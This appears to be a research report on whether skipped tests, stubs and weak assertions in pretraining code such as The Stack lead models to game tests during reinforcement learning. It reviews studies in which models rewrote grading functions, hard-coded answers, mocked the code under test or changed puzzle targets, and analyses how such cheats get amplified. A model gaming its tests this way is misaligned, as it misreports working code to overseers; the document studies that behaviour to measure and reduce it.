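A researcher could also use the same selected files to test stricter filters. Huang and colleagues have published their rules, and Hugging Face has released the Stack-Edu classifiers, so survival rates could be calculated at scores of 3, 3.75 and 4.1. To study rewriting, a researcher could use the data Fujii and colleagues have released from every intermediate stage. They checked 100,000 rewritten samples and found syntax errors in 0.73% after the first rewrite and 0.46% after the second. A researcher could run a detector for stubs and weak assertions on the same number of samples before and after each rewrite, matching the files where possible. This would give the first estimates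 of k and c.

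## What existing measurements show

No published study appears to have counted skipped tests, stub implementations or weak assertions in The Stack or a comparable pretraining corpus. The nearest figures come from audits of pretraining corpora, which look for other problems, mainly security flaws and bad style, and from studies of test smells, which count some of these patterns but only in a few hundred popular projects.

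### An audit of Python functions from The Stack

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran the code search tool Semgrep on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack. It flagged 219,723 of them (4.98%), and another 37,253 (0.84%) had syntax errors. The researchers wanted to find out whether models trained on flawed code write more of it, so they selected functions that suited a training experiment:

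| Step | Functions left |
|---|---|
| Take every function with a docstring from about 24 million Python files | about 73 million |
| Clean the docstrings and drop functions whose description is unsuitable or has fewer than 10 words | about 8 million |
| Drop `pass` functions and functions with "test" in their names | about 7 million |
| Drop functions that are too long or have long descriptions | 5.5 million |
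| Keep 80% for training | 4.4 million |

The third step removed most of the code that someone counting test-weakening patterns would look for, so the 4.98% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of functions with such a pattern.

That step is also the closest thing to a published count of placeholder functions in The Stack. It removed about one million of eight million functions, so `pass` functions made up at most about an eighth of the documented functions. Both totals are rounded to the nearest million, so the true limit could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. Improta and colleagues don't report how many of the removed functions were placeholders and how many were tests. If their rule matched "test" anywhere in a name, it also removed functions such as `get_latest_version`. Requiring a description of at least ten words may have favoured abstract base class methods,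 which often contain only documentation. Stubs that raise `NotImplementedError` or return a constant probably stayed in the data.

Of the 686 Semgrep rules, 582 concern security, but more than half of the issues found were violations of best practice. The most common of these was opening a file without specifying its text encoding.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 400 flagged issues by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75% of them correct. If that rate also held for flagged functions, about 4.9% of functions would have a real issue that Semgrep found. The check covered only flagged issues, so it can't be used to estimate recall.

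An earlier audit by Siddiq and colleagues produced much higher figures. According to Improta and colleagues, the audit used Pylint on three datasets of 117,000 to 251,000 functions and found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions, most often bad indentation and overlong lines. Improta and colleagues had removed such problems from their own data by reformatting all the functions with the tool Black before running Semgrep. This probably explains much of the gap, although the datasets and rules also differed. The share of functions counted as "low-quality" can therefore be 5% or 97% depending on whether the rules include formatting, and neither figure measures problems in tests.

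### Rates for individual test smells

The main figures from the test-smell studies also mostly measure things other than test weakening. Wang and colleagues, using PyNose, found at least one smell in 98% of 248 Python projects and 84% of their test classes. The two most common smells each occurred in almost 90% of projects, but a strict test can easily have both. They are Assertion Roulette, which means that a test has several assertions without error messages, and Conditional Test Logic, which covers any `if`, `for` or `while` in a test.

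Weakening a test can remove a test smell. PyNose flags `assertEqual(median([3, 1, 2]), 2)` as a Magic Number Test because of the unexplained 2. Replacing the line with `assertIsNotNone(median([3, 1, 2]))` removes the flag but weakens the test.

Paul and colleagues ran xNose on 200 C# repositories. These contained 310 test projects (separately built parts of a repository that hold its tests) with 7,159 test classes and 149,369 tests. About 80% of the test classes had a smell. The rates for the four relevant smells were lower:

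| Smell | Test classes with at least one | Test projects with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | 7.26% | 9.81% |
| Empty Test | 16.83% | 4.84% |
| Unknown Test (no assertion) | 23.12% | 24.19% |
| Redundant Assertion | 4.25% | 4.19% |

For Python, Wang and colleagues found empty tests in 0.7% of test classes and 17.7% of projects. They plot the rates for the other three smells and name Unknown Test as one of the most common smells.

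The share of test classes with empty tests was 24 times as high in C# as in Python, but the share of projects with them was much lower. In Python, about 117 classes with empty tests were spread over 44 projects. In C#, about 1,205 such classes were in only 15 test projects, an average of 80 each. The largest C# test project had 1,137 classes. If all of them contained an empty test, leaving out that project would lower the C# rate from 16.83% to 1.1%. The difference between the languages may therefore come from a single development team.

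Martinez and colleagues found a similar concentration in Java, where three projects accounted for 199 of the 427 rotten tests. A sample of a few hundred projects can easily include or miss one like these.

Some of the C# rates also overlap. Every empty test lacks assertions, so the 23.12% of classes with an assertion-free test include the 16.83% with an empty one. That leaves 6.29% of classes with an assertion-free test but no empty test.

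The C# table probably contains some errors. It lists ignored tests in 9.81% of 310 projects, but 30 projects would be 9.68% and 31 would be 10%. It lists another smell in 0.01% of projects, which is less than one project. These may be mistakes in rounding or in the use of percent signs, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

PyNose flagged 8.6% of Python test classes for Exception Handling, its smell for any `try`/`except` or `raise`. If PyNose missed few cases, at most about 8.6% of the classes contained a test that swallows a failed assertion. The actual share is probably much lower because developers have many other reasons to catch an exception in a test.

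### Skips that developers explain

Two studies looked at comments in which developers admit that their test code is a shortcut or unfinished. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt.

*A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) sorts comments that admit technical debt in test code by type. It counts 39 comments about skipped tests and 26 about tests that check too little. One developer wrote that a test "is disabled, as kernel32 ordinal values are not stable". Another admitted that some tests were too simple because they only replaced undefined components. The study attributes most skips to environment limitations or unresolved issues. Skipping a test because of an unresolved issue is closer to hiding a failure than skipping it because of the environment.

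*Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) found that comments admitting technical debt in tests most often marked the tests as incomplete or unimplemented. If the same is true of The Stack, many weak tests with explanatory comments are unfinished, and fewer are tests that a developer disabled after a failure.

Neither study can estimate prevalence, because both start from comments. Their data excludes skip markers that have no explanation or give it in the `reason` argument. Developers who skip a test to hide a bug may also be less likely to write a comment admitting it. The studies are more useful for preparing a labeling guide, since they show what reasons annotators will come across.

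### Popular projects and the rest of GitHub

Wang and colleagues deliberately chose mature projects. They began with 26,072 Python projects that had at least 50 stars and weren't forks, and drew 10,000 at random. Only 4,580 of these had ever changed a file with "test" in its name. They then required at least 1,000 commits, 10 contributors, two years of history and a recent update. This left 450 projects, of which 248 used unittest.

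PyNose found similar rates for almost every smell in 239 additional projects with 500 to 1,000 commits, so the exact commit threshold matters little. This comparison is weak evidence about student exercises or abandoned projects, because the additional projects had to meet all the other selection criteria.

For their C# sample, Paul and colleagues took the 200 most-starred repositories that their owners had tagged with the topic "xUnit". Developers who tag their repositories with a test framework may care more about testing than others. Some of the repositories may also be testing tools or tutorials, which could contain empty or skipped tests as demonstrations.

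Most repositories are small, and many have no tests. Gonzalez, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns*, searched 82,447 GitHub projects for test files:

| Lines of code | Projects | With test files |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 38,379 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25,425 | 16.5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13,322 | 31.0% |
| 100,000 or more | 5,321 | 67.2% |

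The paper gives an overall figure of 17%, although the counts by size add up to 18%. Both are probably too low, because a file counted as a test file only if it imported one of 251 known test frameworks and contained a typical keyword. The search covered 48 languages but found frameworks in only nine. The 858 Go projects, for example, contributed no tests.

Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, found test files in 57.0% of an ordinary control group of 335 repositories and in about 90% of popular projects. The 57.0% isn't directly comparable with the 2017 figure, which is less than a third as large, because the researchers identified tests by file path and matched the control group to repositories with at least five stars, which excludes most of GitHub. Among repositories with tests, the median number of test files was 15 in the control group and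 234.5 to 327 in the three groups of popular projects.

This bias matters most for a share of repositories. A share of test functions depends mainly on the large projects, which contain most of the tests. In *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (2023), the Python projects had a median of 18 tests and a mean of 85.9, and one had 6,315. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) covers 876,186 tests, of which projects with fewer than 100 lines of code contributed only 3.5%. (Both studies count each set of inputs to a test as a separate test, which makes some projects look larger.)

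PyNose and xNose are therefore better evidence about the tests in The Stack than about its repositories. They still leave out the many medium-sized projects with a few dozen tests and one or two developers. No published comparison shows whether those developers skip tests more or less often than developers of the projects studied.

### A rough range for skipped tests in C#

The C# results include a rate for ignored tests and the total number of tests, so they allow a rough estimate of the share of skipped C# test functions in The Stack. Paul and colleagues flagged about 520 of 7,159 classes. Converting this into a share of the corpus's test functions requires two assumptions.

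The share of tests that developers skipped depends on how many they skipped in each of the 520 flagged classes. If they skipped one per class, the share is 0.35% of the 149,369 tests. If they skipped every test in those classes, and the classes had the average 20.9 tests each, the share is 7.3%. The middle estimate below assumes three skipped tests per class, which is a guess.

Suppose that half of the corpus's C# tests come from projects unlike those in the study, and that developers in these projects skip tests half as often, equally often or twice as often as developers in the studied projects.

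| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of skipped tests per flagged class varies (1, 3 or 20.9) | 0.35% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Only the skip rate in other projects varies (half, equal or double) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Both vary | 0.3% | 1.0% | 11% |

The first assumption changes the result by a factor of 21, compared with a factor of 2 for the second. For the other projects alone to raise the middle estimate to 7.3%, their developers would have to skip tests about 13 times as often as developers in the studied projects.

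The larger uncertainty is easier to remove because xNose examines each test separately and its results are public. A researcher could count the ignored tests directly instead of the classes that contain them. The remaining range would then depend mainly on the other projects, and measuring those requires data from the corpus itself.

The range doesn't account for several other sources of error. The validation of xNose included only one ignored test, so its recall for ignored tests is almost unknown. Many C# projects also use the frameworks NUnit or MSTest, which xNose doesn't cover. Removing near-duplicates could raise or lower the share.

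Skipped tests would make up a much smaller share of all C# code than of C# tests. Gonzalez and colleagues found that large projects average 0.08 lines of test code per line of other code, so tests are about 7% of the code. If developers skip 1% of tests, and those tests are of typical length, skipped tests make up less than 0.1% of the code.

### AI-written tests in newer snapshots

The test-smell studies used projects from 2023 or earlier, so their tests are mostly human-written. Rates from these studies may not hold for The Stack v3, whose crawl ended in August 2025, or for a later snapshot.

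Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Coding agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Agents made 7% of all commits that changed tests, and 17% of those in repositories created in 2025.

The agents' share of the tests in v3 is probably well below 7%, because all the repositories in the study contained configuration files for coding agents, which most repositories on GitHub lacked in 2025. A snapshot also contains tests from many earlier years. However, the researchers identified agents by the author information in commits, so they missed code that a model wrote and a developer committed under their own name.

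The study's main subject was mocks, stand-in objects that replace a real part of the program during a test. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for other test commits. A mock clearly weakens a test if it replaces the code under test:

```python
def test_median():
    median = Mock(return_value=2)
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

This test never calls the real `median`, so it passes whatever that function does. Its assertion looks as strict as the original, so a detector that searches for weak assertions would miss the test. The study counts commits that add mocks of any kind, so it doesn't show how often agents write tests like this one.

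In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the mocks and related assertions from 165 sets of Java and Python tests and had six language models and three coding agents fill them in. The agents' tests ran successfully more often than those of the models working alone, especially in Java, but they didn't consistently match the behaviour of the original mocks better or catch more faults.

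The benchmark also provides some evidence about human-written tests. The Java part began with 59 test suites from real projects, and the researchers added checks to 53 of them because the originals left some behaviour unverified. The number of ordinary assertions rose from 117 to 201, and assertions about mocks rose from 61 to 126. A syntax-based count would miss a test that has one good assertion but lacks another.

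Older models also matter, because v3 contains code that developers accepted from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023) reports that up to 37% of the C# tests generated by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, had no assertions, and 31% never called the method they were supposed to test. By comparison, 23% of the C# test classes in the xNose study contained at least one test without assertions, and the share of individual tests without assertions could be as low as 1%. But the Codex figures describe raw output, and developers may have corrected or discarded many such tests before committing them.

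The newest evidence concerns vibe coding, in which people describe a program to an AI tool and accept the code with little or no review. Hora and colleagues collected 335 repositories whose owners described them as vibe-coded, and 52.8% had tests. The share rose from 31.0% for repositories created between February and June 2025 to 65.2% for those created between July and November 2026. Few of these tests can be in v3, but a snapshot from late 2026 would contain many more. One possible reason for the rise is that agents write tests to check their own work without being asked.

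Nearly half of the vibe-coded repositories with tests had them in the first commit. If an agent writes a weak assertion in that commit, it doesn't count as test weakening, because there was no stricter version before it. The study didn't assess how good the tests were.

So far, AI-written tests probably have a limited effect on the overall share of weak tests. Suppose that 5% of human-written tests are weak and 15% of AI-written tests are. If AI models wrote 2% of the tests in a snapshot, the overall share of weak tests would be 5.2%. If they wrote 17%, it would be 6.7%. In the second case, though, AI models would have written 38% of the weak tests.

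A researcher can separate some of this code in v3 by searching the *stack-v3-full* metadata, which lists every file's path, for names such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`. These files indicate repositories set up for coding agents. Comparing the rate of weak tests in these repositories with the rate in similar ones without such files would give a first indication of the difference. The comparison would understate the difference if developers in the second group also used AI tools.

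## Whether frequency in the corpus predicts test gaming by models

Even an exact count of skipped tests in The Stack would not show that human code teaches models to game their tests. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The pretraining corpus contains test-weakening code.
2. A model that trains on the corpus learns to write such code.
3. The model writes it when tests determine the reward.
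4. Reinforcement learning turns occasional attempts into a habit.

Frequency can predict gaming only if the amount of test-weakening code in the corpus also matters. If halving the number of skip markers delayed a model's first exploit by only a few training steps, the count would be of little use to a developer.

The claim about the corpus is the safest of these, although a snapshot doesn't show how many of the skip markers followed a failure.

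### From training data to generated code

Improta and colleagues, whose audit flagged 4.98% of Python functions from The Stack, also tested whether training on such functions affects the code a model writes. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all 4.4 million functions and a second copy on the 4.16 million left after removing those with flagged issues or syntax errors. Each copy then wrote code for the same 551,641 functions, given a description and a signature for each.

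Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. Correctness hardly changed, with the two copies solving 51% and 50% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with tests.

Cleaning the data therefore removed about 63% of the flagged output. Syntax errors fell only from 7.13% to 6.68%, even though Semgrep had found and removed those from the training data too. This is probably because models make most syntax errors by mistake but copy habits such as opening a file without naming its encoding. A skip marker is more like a habit, since it is valid code that someone chose to write.

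The frequencies of individual issues in the output matched those in the training data less closely. Violations of best practice made up 53% of the issues in the training data but 25% of those in the first copy's output. Maintainability problems rose from about 20% to 65%, partly because the model wrote `if` statements whose branches do the same thing, which human programmers rarely write. Removing a kind of flaw from the training data can thus reduce it in the output, even if its share of the training data poorly predicts its share of the output.

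The experiment is only indirect evidence about test weakening. Improta and colleagues had excluded tests and `pass` functions. They also fine-tuned an existing model and measured its output immediately afterwards, whereas pretraining uses a far larger corpus and is followed by several other training stages. They compared only two datasets, so the results don't show whether removing half the flawed functions would have had half the effect.

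*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on flaws in training data and generated code. Fourteen papers link incorrect or outdated training code to incorrect output, and ten link vulnerable training code to insecure output. Only one links maintainability problems in training code to those in output, and it measured only the output and suggested the training data as an explanation. According to the review, few studies change one property of a dataset and hold everything else constant. Fujii and colleagues did so in their work on rewritten code, and models wrote more correct code after they removed training samples that don't compile.

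The review also covers an experiment on test code using CleanTest, a filter for Java training data. CleanTest removes syntax errors, tests unrelated to the method they accompany, and empty exception handlers, which can hide a failed assertion. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data wrote tests that covered more boundary cases and found more bugs, but the share of StarCoder's tests that compiled fell by 10.61%. The effect of removing empty handlers alone is unknown.

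Models don't simply reproduce human testing habits, though. Milanese cites earlier research in which AI-written tests contained more assertions than human ones, but Hora and Robbes found that agents added mocks more often than other developers did. A model's rate of weak tests could therefore be well above or below the rate in its corpus.

### Attempts when tests determine the reward

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with reinforcement learning on their two-file arithmetic puzzle, with no additional fine-tuning beforehand. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle. All eight had presumably seen a great deal of public code with skips and stubs, so exposure alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to cheat.

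These runs also do not suggest that models trained on more code are always more likely to cheat. At 7 billion parameters, the coding version of Qwen2.5 learned to cheat and the general version did not, while at 3 billion parameters only the general version did.

The general 3B model also cheated in a way that a count of skip markers would miss. It changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, without editing the test. This is like changing the expected median from 2 to 1 because the broken function returns 1.

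In *From Rebound to Remedy*, models rewrote tests from the first steps of reinforcement learning. Many attempts included a new version of `run_tests()`, the function that graded them. Most of these early versions contained real assertions, which the model's own solution then failed. The models went back to trying to solve the problems, but after about 25 steps they began rewriting `run_tests()` again, this time with print statements instead of assertions.

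The early versions look like ordinary test code, so the process may have started from the general human habit of writing tests, and nobody would want to filter tests out of a corpus. The later versions assert nothing, which matches a pattern in the labeling guide. However, the models produced them after the reward had penalised stricter versions, so the idea need not have come from the corpus.

A model may also be capable of an exploit and not use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

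### How a few examples can take over

The best evidence of amplification comes from the second half of the Countdown-Code experiments. Khalifa and colleagues asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to solve about 16,000 puzzles and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats, which o4-mini produced unprompted. The researchers fine-tuned other models on the solutions and then applied reinforcement learning.

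All the models began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated without this fine-tuning, ended at 96.3%. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, Qwen's cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved more puzzles honestly than in any other condition tested. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the cheats in its fine-tuning data.

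The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, mostly hard-coded answers:

| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | LeetCode problems, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

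The paper takes the higher HumanEval figure for the coding model as a sign that specialised pretraining makes models more susceptible. The evidence for this is weak. With one solution per problem, a gap of 0.03 would be well within sampling error, and on the harder LeetCode problems the general model cheated more. A third model, Qwen3-8B, was at 0.03 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.17 only after reinforcement learning. (A language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81.)

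These experiments support the claim about amplification but not the earlier ones. The fine-tuning data contained complete cheats on the same puzzle, immediately before reinforcement learning, whereas a skip marker in a pretraining file is a fragment that the model saw much earlier, among trillions of other tokens.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 fine-tuning examples, using 5%, 10% or 20%. More cheats led to earlier cheating in all three small models they tested. The final cheating rate depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 0.8 at all three percentages, while Qwen2.5-3B reached only 0.19 with 5% cheats and around 0.5 with 10% or 20%.

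The paper concludes that the share of cheats matters, and contrasts this with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough whatever the size of the dataset. But every dataset had 2,000 examples, so the three shares correspond to 100, 200 and 400 cheats, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

If test gaming depends on the absolute number of test-weakening examples rather than their share of the corpus, even a very low percentage is not reassuring, because 0.1% of the v3 training set is still 4.9 billion tokens. Removing half of the skipped tests might then have no effect on test gaming.

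### Rare exploits and repeated attempts

Even an unlikely exploit can turn up over many attempts. At 256 attempts per training step, a typical number for small experiments, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives these chances that it appears at least once:

| p | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 23% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 23% |
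| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

If removing half of the skip markers from a corpus cut p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the average wait for the first exploit would rise from about four steps to about eight, a negligible delay in a run of several hundred steps. A reduction to one in a million would matter more, but a longer run or more attempts per step could offset this.

What happens after the first exploit depends on the other attempts. Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If k of G attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so each rewarded attempt gets the weight

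(1 − k/G) / (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k).

If a cheat is the only success in 16 attempts, its weight is 3.9. The weight falls to 1 if seven honest solutions also succeed, and to 0.26 if 14 do. Training therefore strengthens a rare cheat most on problems the model can't solve honestly.

*From Rebound to Remedy* reports results that fit this. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to cheating on them. When the researchers limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner, and they did so sooner still when the limit was lower.

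### Two findings about the starting rate

Jessica Li's experiments at the AI company Prime Intellect suggest that the starting rate is informative. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with a billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward went to stories that contained a certain word. The prompt never mentioned the word. In separate runs with different words, Li recorded how often the model used the word before training and how many steps it took to reach half of all stories:

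| Word | Before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling saved three to five steps. Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Li concludes that rarity delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. (The percentages are what a sample of 640 stories would give, in which "Tuesday" would have occurred once and "copper" twice, so the differences among the rarest words are uncertain.)

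Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, cite Li's work but emphasize other factors. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 reinforcement learning runs covering 33 training recipes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. In some comparisons, a model that hacked more at the start reached onset later than one that hacked less. Onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and between repeated runs of the same recipe.

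Li kept the model, prompt and training settings the same and changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. A starting rate can predict the order of onset among otherwise identical runs but fail as a predictor when other conditions vary.

Li's other experiments support this reading. When the hidden word was always "silver", takeover came after 38 to 77 steps, depending on how the visible part of the task was scored. Deng and colleagues call the starting rate insufficient, but their simulator still starts from each problem's initial rates of correct and hacked solutions. For eight held-out recipes, the simulator predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs of the same recipe.

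The definition of a hack may explain some of the disagreement. In most SimHack runs, the model was told that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, and it could write that function itself. Deng and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack if the model's version was strictly weaker than the official tests, even if the solution was correct. An honest programmer who wrote three assertions where the official suite has dozens could meet that definition. The starting rate may therefore include ordinary test-writing, which needn't develop into cheating.

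Changing the order of the training problems can delay test gaming, and it is much cheaper than pretraining a new model on a filtered corpus. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings, which in real runs delayed the onset of test gaming by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

### Context and raw frequency

Tests skipped after a failure matter more to the conjecture than tests skipped on particular platforms, so the corpus with more skips doesn't always pose the greater risk. Suppose two corpora have 10,000 tests each, and in both, ten tests have a nearby comment that mentions a failure.

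| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests | 100 | 300 |
| Skipped tests with a failure mentioned | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Overall skip rate | 1% | 3% |
| Skip rate where a failure is mentioned | 50% | 20% |

Corpus B has three times as many skips as corpus A, perhaps mostly for Windows, but a model would learn more strongly from corpus A to skip tests that fail. Models encounter failing solutions during reinforcement learning, so pretraining on corpus A could lead to a higher probability p of test gaming.

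Generated tests also depend heavily on context. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests* (2023), the share of Codex's tests with the Assertion Roulette smell ranged from 16.8% to 61.0% across three versions of the context in the prompt, even though the training corpus was the same.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) separated frequency from context in an artificial task. They pretrained small models to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, such as replacing `dff` with `b`. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for reducing a long string to a single target symbol within a token limit, which required shortcuts that combined several replacements.

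Models that had seen many replacements in a row during pretraining learned these shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained a control model on data with the same overall share of replacements but fewer in a row. It did no better than models that had seen replacements less often, so the order of the steps mattered more than their number.

If code works in the same way, a thousand isolated skip markers could matter less than a few complete sequences in which a test fails, a developer adds a skip and the build passes. Such sequences occur in commit histories, issue discussions and records of coding agents, but not in The Stack v3. However, software is very different from symbol strings, so the result may not carry over.

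The same study weakens the idea that removing a pattern would remove the behaviour. On the hardest strings, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16. It had learned to build the shortcuts from simpler steps. A model that can edit a file and write `return True` likewise has the skills it needs to disable a test, even if it has never seen a skip marker.

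Frequency in pretraining can nevertheless affect the outcome of reinforcement learning even when it barely changes the starting rate. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical datasets, each with a recognisable solution format. Reinforcement learning usually made one format dominant. In one case, a model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM, but TinyGSM's format became dominant. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining left the initial proportions similar but made its format dominant instead, although its solutions were less accurate.

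A corpus could therefore make test gaming more likely even if nobody can detect a difference before reinforcement learning starts. Two other studies also find that pretraining data affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that data composition mattered more than model size for whether early reinforcement learning succeeded. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to apply different strategies from its pretraining data to different problems. By the same mechanism, a model might pass the tests it can and skip the rest. All three studies concern reasoning problems, and none of them counts weakened tests.

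### Other sources of the first exploit

A model may discover an exploit by trial and error. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory of earlier games and a way to access the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. They learned it during the session, regardless of what they had learned from human code before.

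More capable models may find exploits by reasoning rather than by chance. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and choose actions that earn a high reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied an earlier stage, in which a model learns during training to predict what the reward will accept. This ability forecast the onset of hacking even while the hacking rate was low. If models plan their exploits, the number of skip markers in the corpus should matter less as models improve.

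Written descriptions may also influence whether models game tests. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding positive text about AI systems to the pretraining data improved the models' scores on alignment tests, and some of the effect remained after later fine-tuning. Preliminary experiments by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that documents about reward hacking can also affect behaviour. However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief, even in debate, but still misbehaved more broadly when it learned to hack.

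The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning data, because Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from otherwise similar data and the behaviour disappeared. The effect of fine-tuning data also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. Without being told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. When explicitly told to look for them, both models used exploits in about 35% of cases.

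The form of an exploit can help identify its source. In the Countdown-Code experiments, the model that had seen cheats during fine-tuning almost always overrode the test, whereas the model that learned through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. If models first learned exploits from human code, they should use forms that are common in repositories, such as a skip marker with a stated reason, more often than rare ones.

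### An experiment with matched corpora

The direct way to test the conjecture is to pretrain models on corpora that differ only in their test-weakening code, then give them identical reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done this. *Echo Chamber* offers a template for varying one part of the pretraining data, and the control in the symbol-rewriting study shows how to separate frequency from context.

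An experiment on skip markers could use four versions of one corpus:

| Version | Change | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | none | the starting point |
| No skips | delete each marker but keep the test | whether removal helps |
| Four times as many | copy markers and their reasons onto other tests | whether the amount matters |
| Same number, other reasons | replace reasons that mention failures with platform reasons | whether context matters |

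Deleting whole files would also remove good tests, so only the markers should change. Code from v1 would be a suitable base because it predates the wide use of coding assistants. All versions should leave out documents about reward hacking, and any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning should use the same checked solutions without cheats.

During reinforcement learning, the models would need permission to edit the tests, and a skipped test would have to count as a pass. The environment should also allow an exploit that is equally common in all four corpora, such as exiting early with a success status. If removing skips from the corpus reduces both exploits, the corpus has affected a general tendency to cheat, but if it reduces only skipping, the models were copying a specific pattern.

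Researchers should measure p, the probability that a model games a test on a given attempt, before reinforcement learning starts. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 47,000 attempts per corpus. Showing each model a failing test and measuring the probability it assigns to `skip` as the next token would take less compute.

Hacking starts at such different points in different runs that one run per corpus couldn't show whether the corpus matters. If the standard deviation of the starting point is 40% of its average, which is a guess, detecting a 25% difference between corpora takes about 40 runs per corpus. If each run uses as much A100 time as the smaller SimHack runs did on average, that is roughly 530 hours per corpus, not counting pretraining. The 40 runs should start from several separately pretrained models, because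 runs from the same model share its peculiarities.

Several results are possible:

- If p falls and onset comes later when the skips are gone, the conjecture is right and the frequency is worth monitoring.
- If p falls but onset stays the same, repeated attempts make up for the difference.
- Onset might change without any visible change in p, as the formats did in *Echo Chamber*, in which case testing a model before reinforcement learning would miss the risk.
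- If only the version with other reasons differs from the natural one, a corpus study should count skips that mention a failure and ignore the total.

Even if corpus frequency didn't predict test gaming in small models, it might still do so in large ones. In *Echo Chamber*, models with 150 million parameters favoured different formats from models with a billion parameters after training on the same data.

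A smaller first experiment would repeat the one by Improta and colleagues with the tests left in. One copy of a model would train on all the test functions and another on the same functions without skip markers. Both would then complete a test file after seeing the output of a failed run. If the two models skipped the failing test equally often, there would be little reason to run the full experiment.
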